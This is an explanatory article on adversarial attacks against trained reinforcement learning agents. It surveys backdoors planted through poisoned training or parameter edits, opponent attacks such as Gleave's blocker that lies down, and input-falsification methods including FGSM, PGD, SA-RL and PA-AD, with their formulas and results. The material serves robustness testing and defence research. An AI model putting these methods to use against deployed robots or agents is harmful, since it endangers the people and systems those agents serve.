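# Adversarial policies as robustness tests for deployed reinforcement learning agents

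## What does it mean to attack a trained agent after deployment?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score better. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, automated trading and driving. An adversarial policy is a second program, trained by the same method, whose score rises when the first one fails. The program under attack, the *victim*, has finished its training and no longer changes. The attacker's task is to find situations the victim handles badly.

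A two-legged robot learning to walk in a simulator illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. Many times a second, the agent receives an *observation* (the angles and speeds of the robot's joints) and responds with an *action* (a set of motor torques). Each action earns a *reward*, a number set by a rule that the designers wrote. The rule might give a point for every centimetre forward and deduct many points for a fall. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting pose to a fall or a time limit, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return.

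The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Training usually maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as how slippery the floor is, whereas an observation includes only the sensor readings. The policy chooses actions from observations, but whether the robot falls depends on the true state, and some attacks work entirely by exploiting the difference between the two.

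### Attacks on the agent and attacks on its training

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), sorts them by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, the model or the code while the system is still learning. In an evasion attack, such as an adversarial policy, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and manipulates what it encounters in use.

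A backdoor attack involves both training and deployment. The attacker plants a hidden reaction in the agent during training, then sets it off with a trigger after deployment. *PNAct* (2025) describes how this usually becomes possible, which is that a user outsources the training or downloads a ready-made model from a third party. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the navigation policy of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, by tampering with 5% of the training steps. They trained the policy in simulation and tested it on the physical robot. When no trigger was visible, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 89.1% of trials, against 91.1% for a clean policy, a gap that an ordinary acceptance test could easily miss. When a small printed patch lay on the floor in front of it, the robot carried out the attacker's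 chosen manoeuvre, such as driving straight at an obstacle, in 83.5% of trials.

An attacker can insert a backdoor after training is finished. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, did this to agents for Atari video games by editing the models' parameters, with no access to training data. The trigger can also be behavior rather than an object. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BackdooRL, whose trigger is a particular sequence of moves by an opponent. A spectator would have trouble telling this apart from an adversarial policy, but somebody put the backdoor there, whereas an adversarial policy exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training.

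### Why the victim stays fixed

Work on adversarial policies generally assumes that the victim's weights do not change during the attack. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) justifies this on the grounds that engineers validate safety-critical models and then freeze them, since further training could introduce untested faults.

Regulators' documents support that description, though not yet for reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance to models that are "frozen" at approval, and excluded reinforcement learning. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026, includes it. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI medical devices then on the American market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt after sale.

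Assuming that the victim never learns also makes the attacker's problem much easier. The victim's reactions become part of the environment, so the contest between two agents becomes a Markov decision process for one, and the attacker can use an off-the-shelf training algorithm on it. A victim that kept learning would change the environment while the attacker trained.

A victim with fixed weights can still react differently to the same observation, because many policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution and some networks carry a memory from one step to the next. But the victim cannot learn to avoid a trick, even after losing to it a thousand times.

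The assumption fails for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. It also fails, more gradually, when the maker ships updates. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a procedure under which a manufacturer describes certain changes in advance and may make them after the device is on sale. An attack result applies to the version that the attacker faced, so after an update someone has to run the attack again to find out whether it still works.

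### From altered pixels to awkward opponents

The first evasion attacks on reinforcement learning agents date from 2017 and came out of research on how small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can mislead image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to agents playing four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three algorithms, froze them, and altered each frame before it reached the network, using the network's gradients to find the most harmful changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases.

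A change that small disappears when the frame is saved as an ordinary 8-bit image, whose brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. In effect, this attacker writes directly into the network's input. Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong the most damaging change added a fake ball below the real one. No game or training algorithm was immune, although agents trained with DQN, one of the three algorithms, tended to be the most vulnerable.

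Working at the same time on Pong alone, Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected their agent, while crafted changes of 0.001 were enough to defeat it. The choice of pixels therefore mattered far more than the amount of disturbance. They also tested the timing of attacks. An agent of this kind internally estimates how much reward it is about to collect, and altering about 120 frames per episode when that estimate was high did much more damage than altering about 125 spread evenly through the game. Attacks on an image classifier can't exploit timing in this way because a classifier has no crucial moments.

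In 2019 Gleave and colleagues argued that a real attacker can seldom alter a victim's observations directly. Other drivers and pedestrians can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but only by moving around. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A rival trader's orders to an exchange appear in the victim's data feed, but the rival cannot change anyone else's orders. The researchers therefore tested whether an attacker could succeed just by behaving oddly in front of the victim, and found that in simulations with humanoid robots it often could.

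People can alter some of what a camera sees, so the objection is only partly right. NIST lists attacks in which researchers fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. The TurtleBot3 patch did something similar to a moving robot, with the help of a planted backdoor. Such control is partial, since the patch changed the camera image but not the robot's laser range readings.

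An adversary can attack the victim in two ways. In an *input attack*, the adversary falsifies the victim's observations. At each step it adds a change a, no larger than some perturbation budget ε, to the true state s, so that a victim with policy π chooses π(s + a) instead of π(s). For example, the walking robot's knee is bent at 30 degrees, but the network receives 31, and the motors respond to the false reading. In an *opponent attack*, the adversary controls another body in the same world. The walking robot's sensors are accurate, but the opponent is lying across its path in a posture that the robot never encountered in training.

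Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" in two ways. Gleave and colleagues use it for an opponent in a shared world, a definition meant to exclude direct changes to the victim's observations. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applies it both to such opponents and to attackers that change observations, including one trained to falsify a simulated walking robot's inputs until the robot leans forward and falls. The term has the wider sense here because, against a fixed victim, both kinds of attacker face a Markov decision process and can train in the same way. However, a success rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other, so it always matters which kind an experiment used.

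The 2017 Atari attacks computed each change anew from the current frame and did not learn from experience, so they were not adversarial policies in either sense. Because a learned attacker trains over whole episodes, it can take a harmless-looking step now to set up a fall two seconds later.

### What the attacker knows

A description of an attacker's goal, knowledge and powers is a *threat model*. Knowledge of the victim comes in three grades:

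- With *black-box* access the attacker sees only how the victim behaves.
- With *gray-box* access it can also feed the victim's network any input it likes and read the output.
- With *white-box* access it has the weights, and can compute from them how each input affects each action.

Gray-box access gives an attacker a significant advantage over black-box access, because the attacker can find out what the victim would do in situations that have not arisen and use the answers to plan ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their attacker this access to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They point out that anyone who can run a copy of the victim has this access, which covers open-source programs and many commercial ones.

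Labels for an attacker's level of access vary by author. NIST classes query access to a model as "black-box" and reserves "gray-box" for cases such as knowing a network's architecture but not its parameters. Huang and colleagues used "black-box" for an attacker who has the victim's training environment, trains a separate agent in it, and then uses attacks that work on that agent against the victim. In most of the games they tested, these attacks seriously reduced the victim's performance, though less than attacks that used the victim's own weights.

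A black-box attacker may still be powerful in other ways. The attacker in Zheng and colleagues has no access to the victim's architecture, weights or training rewards, but it sees the current state of the environment at every step and, in the input attacks, can write to the victim's sensors. Gleave and colleagues allow unlimited play against the victim, and their attackers used 20 million time steps. An attacker could not collect that much experience against a real car on the road, so in practice it needs a simulator that contains the victim or a good copy of it.

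### Security and testing

People build these attackers for two reasons, and the same result can matter a great deal for one and little for the other.

The security reason for testing a deployed agent this way is that someone may really attack it. For this purpose, an attack matters if a plausible attacker could get the access, pay for the training and carry out the behaviour in the world. Evidence from other kinds of machine learning suggests that real attackers often choose simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

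Adversarial policies can be useful for testing even when nobody is likely to attack the agent. Gleave and colleagues suggest that they can uncover unexpected failures in benign settings, where the attacker serves as a way to search for the victim's mistakes. Giving the attacker extensive access is reasonable in testing because the developer owns the agent and can use its weights. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. The 2019 objection also loses some of its force, because sensors can drift and break without an attacker. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attacker might have succeeded. Ruling out every attack within a stated limit requires a mathematical proof, known as a certificate.

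A successful attack reveals a fault, but not how often that fault will cause failures in normal use. The attacker searches for the most harmful error available, and random noise rarely produces it. Kos and Song's agent coped with random noise twenty times as large as the crafted changes that defeated it. Suppose an attacker discovers that the walking robot falls whenever its knee sensor reads two degrees high at one particular point in the stride. The fault is real, but the developers also need the sensor's error records to learn how often it will make the robot fall.

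## How can an ordinary opponent make a trained agent fail?

The victims in the 2019 experiment by Gleave and colleagues were simulated robots that play one-on-one games. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained them at OpenAI for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), to find out what skills competition would produce. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo two wrestlers try to knock each other down or out of a ring. Most of the robots are humanoids with 17 motorised joints. Each one senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, so the victim's network receives the opponent's posture as a short list of numbers.

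The robots learned by *self-play*, in which two agents train against each other and both improve. Bansal and colleagues matched each agent with randomly chosen older versions of its rival, because training against only the newest version often let one side get too far ahead. The victims trained this way for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. All of their training was against opponents trying to beat them, which is a reason to expect them to be hard to exploit.

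However, the training rewarded those opponents for staying upright as well as for winning. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen, and a successful goalkeeper got 500 extra points for staying upright. The runner therefore probably met fallen blockers mainly when it faced early versions that had not yet learned to balance.

### Turning two players into one

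A two-player game of this kind is a *Markov game*. It is like a Markov decision process, except that the next state and the rewards depend on both players' actions. If the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), and the attacker receives r(s, a, b). In a zero-sum game, the victim receives −r(s, a, b).

The attacker controls a but not b. But a victim with fixed weights always draws b from the same distribution π(b | s), so averaging over the victim's possible actions gives new transitions and a new reward:

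P_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_α(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) r(s, a, b)

For continuous motor torques, an integral replaces the sum. The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either formula, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Some of the victims also carry a memory from step to step, so for them s must include the contents of that memory, which the attacker cannot see.

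An attacker who knew P_α, the transition dynamics when the victim follows its fixed policy π, could calculate a good policy directly. But a black-box attacker cannot read the network that contains π, so even a perfect copy of the physics simulator gives them only P, the dynamics of the game itself. They can still sample from P_α by playing against the victim, and reinforcement learning needs only those samples.

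Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same algorithm that had produced the victims. PPO runs a batch of episodes, estimates which actions did better than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The adversary started from random weights and received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It received no extra reward for confusing the victim or behaving strangely.

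In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said he had not expected this to work. A beginner almost never beats a competent victim by luck, and an attacker that never wins has little to learn from. The original training had avoided this problem by giving the robots points for standing and moving early on. Gleave credited a co-author, Michael Dennis, with persisting. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which was less than 3% of the victim's own training and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

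### Exploitability

Game theorists call the optimal policy in the attacker's single-player problem the *best response* to the victim. Every two-player zero-sum game also has a *value*, v*, which is the attacker's expected result when both sides play optimally. If v(α, π) is the expected result of attacker α against victim π, then

exploitability(π) = max_α v(α, π) − v*

Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that no adversary could exploit an optimal victim, meaning one that played its part in a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

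In an invented penalty kick, for example, a standing goalkeeper saves 50% of shots, whichever way they go. No other posture saves more against a kicker who picks a side by tossing a coin. The goalkeeper can therefore guarantee a 50% save rate by standing, and the kicker can keep it from exceeding 50% by tossing the coin, so the value of the game is 50%.

Now suppose that training has left one kicker shooting left 90% of the time when the goalkeeper lies down. The lying goalkeeper stops 80% of shots to the left and none to the right, so it saves 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which is 22 points above the value of the game. The kicker's exploitability is therefore at least 22 points, and it could be higher if some untried posture works even better. Lying down is otherwise a poor strategy. Against a kicker who cannot see the goalkeeper's posture and shoots each way half the time, it saves only 0.5 × 0.8 =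 40%, which is 10 points below the value of the game.

A trained attacker only approximates the best response, so its score against an agent is a lower bound on that agent's exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how close this bound comes to the true value in games small enough for an exact calculation. Their attacker, which combined learning with search, faced agents trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It reached about 97% of the exact value in the bluffing game Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. In a much larger poker game, it achieved only 69% of what was available against a player who calls every bet, so a learned attacker can fall well short even when the weakness is obvious to a person.

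Exploitability is also a poor measure of general skill. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

Researchers still train attackers to measure how easily an agent can be exploited. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, this way. Attackers won about one point per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, and did progressively worse against later versions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the success rate of a PPO attacker to compare training methods, and reports that an agent trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all those trained against opponents.

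### The blocker that lies down

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker stays on the ground in a contorted posture, and the runner falls over without the blocker touching it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

If the runner and its normal opponent had reached a Nash equilibrium in training, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 39 percentage points more than that, so the pair was far from equilibrium. That gap doesn't measure the runner's own exploitability, which depends on the unknown value of the game.

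The 86% is the best result from five adversaries, all trained against the only runner Gleave and colleagues had. They also counted every failed run as a win for the blocker, whereas the normal blocker had learned under a rule that rewarded it only if it was still standing at the end.

The other games gave weaker results. In Kick and Defend, an adversarial goalkeeper that wriggled on the ground beat a kicker 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper. In Sumo, a wrestler that falls loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two humanoid victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did. The attack performed poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants".

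Other groups that reran the attack also got lower figures. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports an average win rate of about 50% in these simulated robot games. Results in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) imply 52% in You Shall Not Pass and 9% in Sumo with ants. Both groups were presenting stronger attacks of their own and used the original as a baseline. The 86% came from the best of five runs, which probably explains some of the difference. A real attacker can also pick the best run, so the 86% is more relevant to a worst case, while the lower figures give a better idea of what to expect from a single training run.

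### Is the victim just surprised?

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any opponent on the ground would confuse a runner used to upright ones. They used one opponent that moved its joints at random and another that applied no force, and both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass. The random blocker also ends up flailing on the ground, and Gleave told Filan that it looks much like the adversary to a human viewer, yet the runner gets past it almost every time.

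The same comparison is less informative in the other games. A humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps, so it loses a sumo match whatever the victim does. In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time, so the kickers often missed on their own.

The victims can also cope with other conditions they never met in training. Bansal and colleagues took a robot trained for Sumo, removed its opponent, and pushed it with simulated wind. At the lowest force they tried, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for a robot trained only to walk. The adversary must therefore be doing something more specific than putting the victim in an unfamiliar situation.

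### Blinding the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary works through what the victim sees. They replaced the victim's readings of its opponent's position with constant values typical of the start of an episode and changed nothing else about the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, the blinded runner won 99% of episodes against the adversary, up from 14% when it could see the adversary's position. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins through the runner's observations, because an adversary that won by blocking the runner would still have won.

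Blinding the runner made it lose more often to a normal blocker, a problem the invented kicker did not face. The normal blocker won 78% of the time against the blinded runner, compared with 47% against the runner that could see. Fine-tuning the runner against the adversary is a more practical defence, although a newly trained adversary could still beat the fine-tuned runner.

An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having extra information, because it can always ignore it. This runner could not ignore the blocker's posture, so the information made it vulnerable. The results form a cycle. The adversary usually beats the sighted runner, the blinded runner nearly always beats the adversary, and the normal blocker usually beats the blinded runner but loses narrowly to the sighted one. Such a cycle is surprising in a sport, where a professional footballer reliably beats an amateur. It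 matters because proofs that self-play converges generally assume that players can be ranked from worst to best. In a game with cycles, an agent can keep beating its latest rival without getting any closer to being unbeatable.

Guo and colleagues repeated the blinding test and found that it explains some games much better than others. Their figures give the share of episodes in which the victim won or drew against the rerun of the original attack:

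| Game | Victim can see | Victim blinded |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48% | 97% |
| Kick and Defend | 45% | 97% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 65% | 68% |
| Sumo, ants | 91% | 95% |

In Sumo, blinding the victim hardly helped it. A wrestler that kneels in the centre of the ring is hard to topple, so some of its success may come from ordinary good defence. In the ant version, Guo and colleagues' attacker jumped out of the ring without touching its opponent. The rules scored this as a draw, so the attacker denied the victim a win by exploiting the rules rather than deceiving the victim.

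### Does it matter how much the victim observes?

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of those numbers in humanoid Sumo and 15 in the ant version, where the adversary did much worse. But ants also have four legs and a low centre of mass. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that this confounds the comparison, since a victim that rarely falls over is harder to defeat by confusing it.

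A later experiment, in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), separated the two explanations better. It used Simple Push, a game in which two agents move around a flat surface with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target. The aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender, and tries to reach the target while keeping the defender away. The standard attack failed here.

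Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send the other a meaningless token, chosen from a fixed set, at every step. The tokens didn't affect movement or scoring, so an optimal player would ignore them. The attack worked with 50 or more tokens available but not with 10. No robot's balance was involved, so this supports the idea that attacks work better when the attacker has more ways to influence the victim. The test is imperfect, though, because they had to train new victims for each version, and training became less stable as they added tokens.

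The attack's success also depended on which side the adversary played. As the defender, it scored almost twice as much as a normal defender. As the aggressor, it needed about 20 million training steps to match a normal aggressor and ended only slightly ahead. Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to the aggressor's need to watch its opponent to find the target, which lets an adversarial defender mislead it. If they are right, the attack's success depends on how much the victim relies on what it sees of its opponent, as well as on how much it sees.

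Low dimension does not guarantee safety either. In Laser Tag, a simple game on a grid, the same attack worked well against some victims but poorly against others whose training differed only in its random starting point. A developer who tests one trained agent may therefore learn little about another trained with the same code.

### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victim's *activations*, the values its network computes between input and output. They recorded activations over 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. They calculated how probable the activations from other matches were under this model.

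The victim's activations were least probable when it played against the adversary. But they were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. In humanoid Sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as improbable as those the random opponent produced. Unusual activations therefore indicate that the victim is in an unfamiliar situation, but they don't explain why one strange opponent makes it fall and another does not.

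Gleave guessed, in conversation with Filan, that a kicker might learn to adjust its step to the direction a goalkeeper is facing. The adjustment helps against normal goalkeepers, who produce this cue within a limited range. An adversary that twists its limbs far enough could push the cue well beyond that range and make the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance. This would fit the blinding result and the failure of the random opponents, but the experiments did not identify any such cue.

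The evidence is better on why self-play left the weakness in place. Gleave and colleagues took the victims' normal opponents, which already won many of their games, and continued training them against the fixed victims. These opponents did not improve, while adversaries trained from random weights often overtook them. Gleave interprets this to mean that self-play had reached a *local equilibrium*, in which small changes to an opponent's style brought no gain but a completely different style did. For example, a blocker trained to stand would not easily learn to lie down instead. All of these victims were simulated robots of modest ability, and it was unclear in 2020 whether the attack would also work against stronger agents. Wang and colleagues later beat KataGo at Go.

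### When the players share a goal

The attack relies on the adversary gaining what the victim loses. Outside zero-sum games, a victim's low score may not reflect how well it plays. Gleave and colleagues therefore avoided driving, because it requires cooperation and a driver determined to cause harm can hurt even an ideal driver.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tests adversaries in a game where players score by collecting coins. A standard adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, which would have ruined any partner's score. The paper proposes restricting the adversary to behaviour that would be the best choice with some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with an adversary restricted in this way.

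## How does a learned attacker choose which inputs to falsify?

The opponents described so far could change what the victim saw only by moving their own bodies. An input attacker changes the victim's readings directly, within a perturbation budget ε. At every time step it decides which readings to raise or lower, and by how much. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111 readings. Even an attacker that could only push each reading up or down by a fixed amount would have more than 10³³ options at each step. No attacker can try them all, and the methods differ mainly in how they narrow the choice.

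### Following the gradient

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues used on their Atari agents, works through the victim's own network. The attacker picks a loss J that is high when the network does badly. It computes how J would change if each input number rose slightly, then moves every number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Suppose an agent's preference for moving up in Pong depends equally on 10,000 pixels. FGSM pushes all of them in the harmful direction, so the total effect is 10,000 times that of one pixel. Random noise of the same size pushes about half of the pixels each way, so most of their effects cancel, typically leaving about 100 times the effect of one pixel. This helps explain why Kos and Song's agent withstood noise much larger than the crafted changes that defeated it.

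*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps. After each one, it recomputes the gradient and moves any number outside the budget back to the limit. This usually does more damage, because the gradient at the original input is reliable only near that input. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used ten steps of PGD on an agent that won every game of Pong 21–0. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image, the agent lost every game 0–21.

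Both methods need white-box access to compute the gradient. They also need a loss, and the choice is less obvious than for a classifier, where the attacker wants a wrong label. Huang and colleagues made the agent's preferred action less likely. The *maximal action difference* attack, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, pushes the victim's action as far as possible from the one it would have taken. *BadWAM* (2026) applies a similar objective to robot models that predict both future images and actions. A bounded change to the camera image, recomputed at each decision, cut one model's task success from 96.5% to 43.1%.

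A big change in the action may not reduce the victim's return much, though. A robot might swing a free arm wildly and keep walking. An attacker can choose more damaging inputs with a *critic*, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the return the victim can expect after taking action a in state s. The attacker then looks for the false reading that leads to the action with the lowest Q. Many victims have no such critic, so the *robust Sarsa* attack, also from the 2020 paper, trains one on the victim's observed behavior. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) points out that the attacker sometimes doesn't need a critic. If the victim is optimal and still chooses somewhat at random, its action probabilities already rank the actions from best to worst.

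### Why planning ahead matters

All of these attacks choose each false reading separately. Suppose that a walking robot earns 10 points for each of two steps, so its return without an attack is 20. During the first step, the attacker can give the robot one of two false readings. One makes the robot stumble but leaves it stable, and the other barely slows it down but leaves it off balance.

| | First reward | Second reward | Return |
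|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Stumble, then stable | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Slight slowing, then unstable | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose causing a stumble earns the attacker a reward of 8 immediately and nothing later, while causing instability earns 5 immediately and 10 at the next step. A greedy attacker considers only the immediate reward, so it chooses the stumble and gets a return of 8. An attacker that plans ahead chooses instability and gets 15. If it discounts the second reward by a factor γ, instability is still better when 5 + 10γ > 8, or γ > 0.3.

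An attacker with an accurate critic would choose correctly in this example, because Q includes the later loss. But Q is calculated as if nobody interferes after the current step. Suppose the unstable robot recovers and earns its full 10 points unless the attacker strikes again, and a second strike has no effect on a stable robot. The critic's estimates are 8 + 10 = 18 for instability and 15 for the stumble, so the attacker chooses the stumble. A planner that accounts for its own next strike would still choose instability and hold the return to 8.

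### Choosing false readings by reinforcement learning

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues supplied a formal model for attackers that plan, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one item to the ordinary process: for each state s, a set B(s) of the readings that the attacker may show the victim. In most experiments B(s) contains every reading in which no single number differs from the truth by more than ε. The victim acts on a false state ŝ from this set, while the world moves on from the true state s. If V(s) is the victim's expected return from state s under the worst possible attacker, then

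V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false state appears only in π, the victim's policy, and the true state determines everything else. The attacker has to plan ahead because V(s′) includes all the damage that later false readings can do. Zhang and colleagues proved that the equation has a single solution, and that applying the equation repeatedly from any starting guess approaches it. So each fixed victim without memory has a definite worst-case return.

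Nobody can calculate that solution for a robot with 111 continuous readings, but an attacker can approximate it by trial and error. Just as in the opponent attack, the fixed victim becomes part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is now the false state, and the next state follows with probability Σ_a π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built an attacker on this basis, which later papers call SA-RL. At each step:

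1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a change for every reading.
2. The program clips each change to the budget and shows the victim the result.
3. The victim acts, and the world responds.
4. The attacker receives the victim's reward with its sign reversed.

PPO then trains the attacker's network, as it did for the opponents in the robot games. SA-RL needs only black-box access to the victim's network because it doesn't use the weights or gradients. It also needs the true state, the victim's reward and the ability to overwrite the sensor readings.

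In Ant, with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.15, SA-RL cut the average return from 5,687 to −872. Random noise within the same budget reduced it only to 5,261, and the robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 268. This means the robot more or less stopped under robust Sarsa and walked the wrong way under SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues reported the best result from many settings for both attacks, so an attack from a single training run would probably do less damage.

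In another experiment, the agent under attack had no neural network. It crossed a small grid using a table of the best move in each cell, and the attacker could shift its reported position by one cell. The agent always reached its target without interference, but under attack it repeatedly ran into a trap. The table correctly listed the best moves for an agent that knows exactly where it is, but that plan was dangerous when the reported position could be off by a cell. Making a network less sensitive to small input changes would not remove this kind of fault, because the fault is in the plan itself.

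Researchers still use the method to test new defences. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes each defended agent and trains an attacker against it, keeping every false reading within the budget.

### Splitting the work between a director and an actor

SA-RL has to learn a separate change for every input number, which is feasible for 111 readings but hardly for the thousands of pixels in a video game. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that a false image matters only through its effect on the agent's action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker has much less to decide than a change for every pixel.

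The PA-AD attack has two parts. The *director* is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. It takes the true state as input and chooses a direction in which to push the victim's behaviour, for example towards "move down". The *actor*, which is not trained, uses the victim's gradients, much as PGD does, to find the false input within ε that pushes the victim furthest in that direction. For a robot with continuous motor commands, the director chooses a set of commands, and the actor finds the false reading that brings the victim's output closest to them.

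The search is smaller because the director outputs one number per action or motor, or just picks an action, instead of outputting one number per pixel or sensor. In Ant, that means 8 numbers instead of 111. The director also doesn't have to choose the size of the change. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one strongest attack always uses the full budget in its chosen direction, so the actor can always do the same without weakening the attack. The director must still read the whole image, so only its output is smaller.

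In Pong, PA-AD turned an agent's 21–0 win into a 0–21 loss by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of the limit in the 2020 PGD experiment. SA-RL, with the same number of training steps, hardly affected the agent, which still won by 20 points on average. PA-AD's advantage over attacks that don't plan varied by game. In Road Runner, PA-AD cut the score from 46,278 to 0, while the strongest non-planning attack cut it to 5,765. In Seaquest, PA-AD and the strongest non-planning attack left the agent with similar scores, 2,304 and 2,337.

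Sun and colleagues also attacked four simulated robots that Zhang and colleagues had used in 2021. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Readings | ε | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker (two legs) | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
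| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's largest gain over SA-RL came in Ant, which has by far the most readings, as expected from the argument about search size. SA-RL did better in HalfCheetah. In theory both methods lead to the strongest possible attack, so in every row at least one of them fell short, and the true worst case may be lower than either figure. PA-AD needs white-box access. Zheng and colleagues later compared SA-RL with their own attacker, IMAP, which gets an extra reward for exploring.

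### When to strike, and which readings to change

Some attackers are limited in how many inputs they may falsify as well as in how much they may change each one. Kos and Song (2017) chose when to attack using the victim's estimate of its future reward. Lin and colleagues (2017) instead used what Wang describes as a measure of how strongly the victim prefers one action over the others. A wrong action does little harm when the agent is nearly indifferent, but a single false frame can lose the point when one action is clearly best, such as when the ball in a video game is about to pass the agent's paddle.

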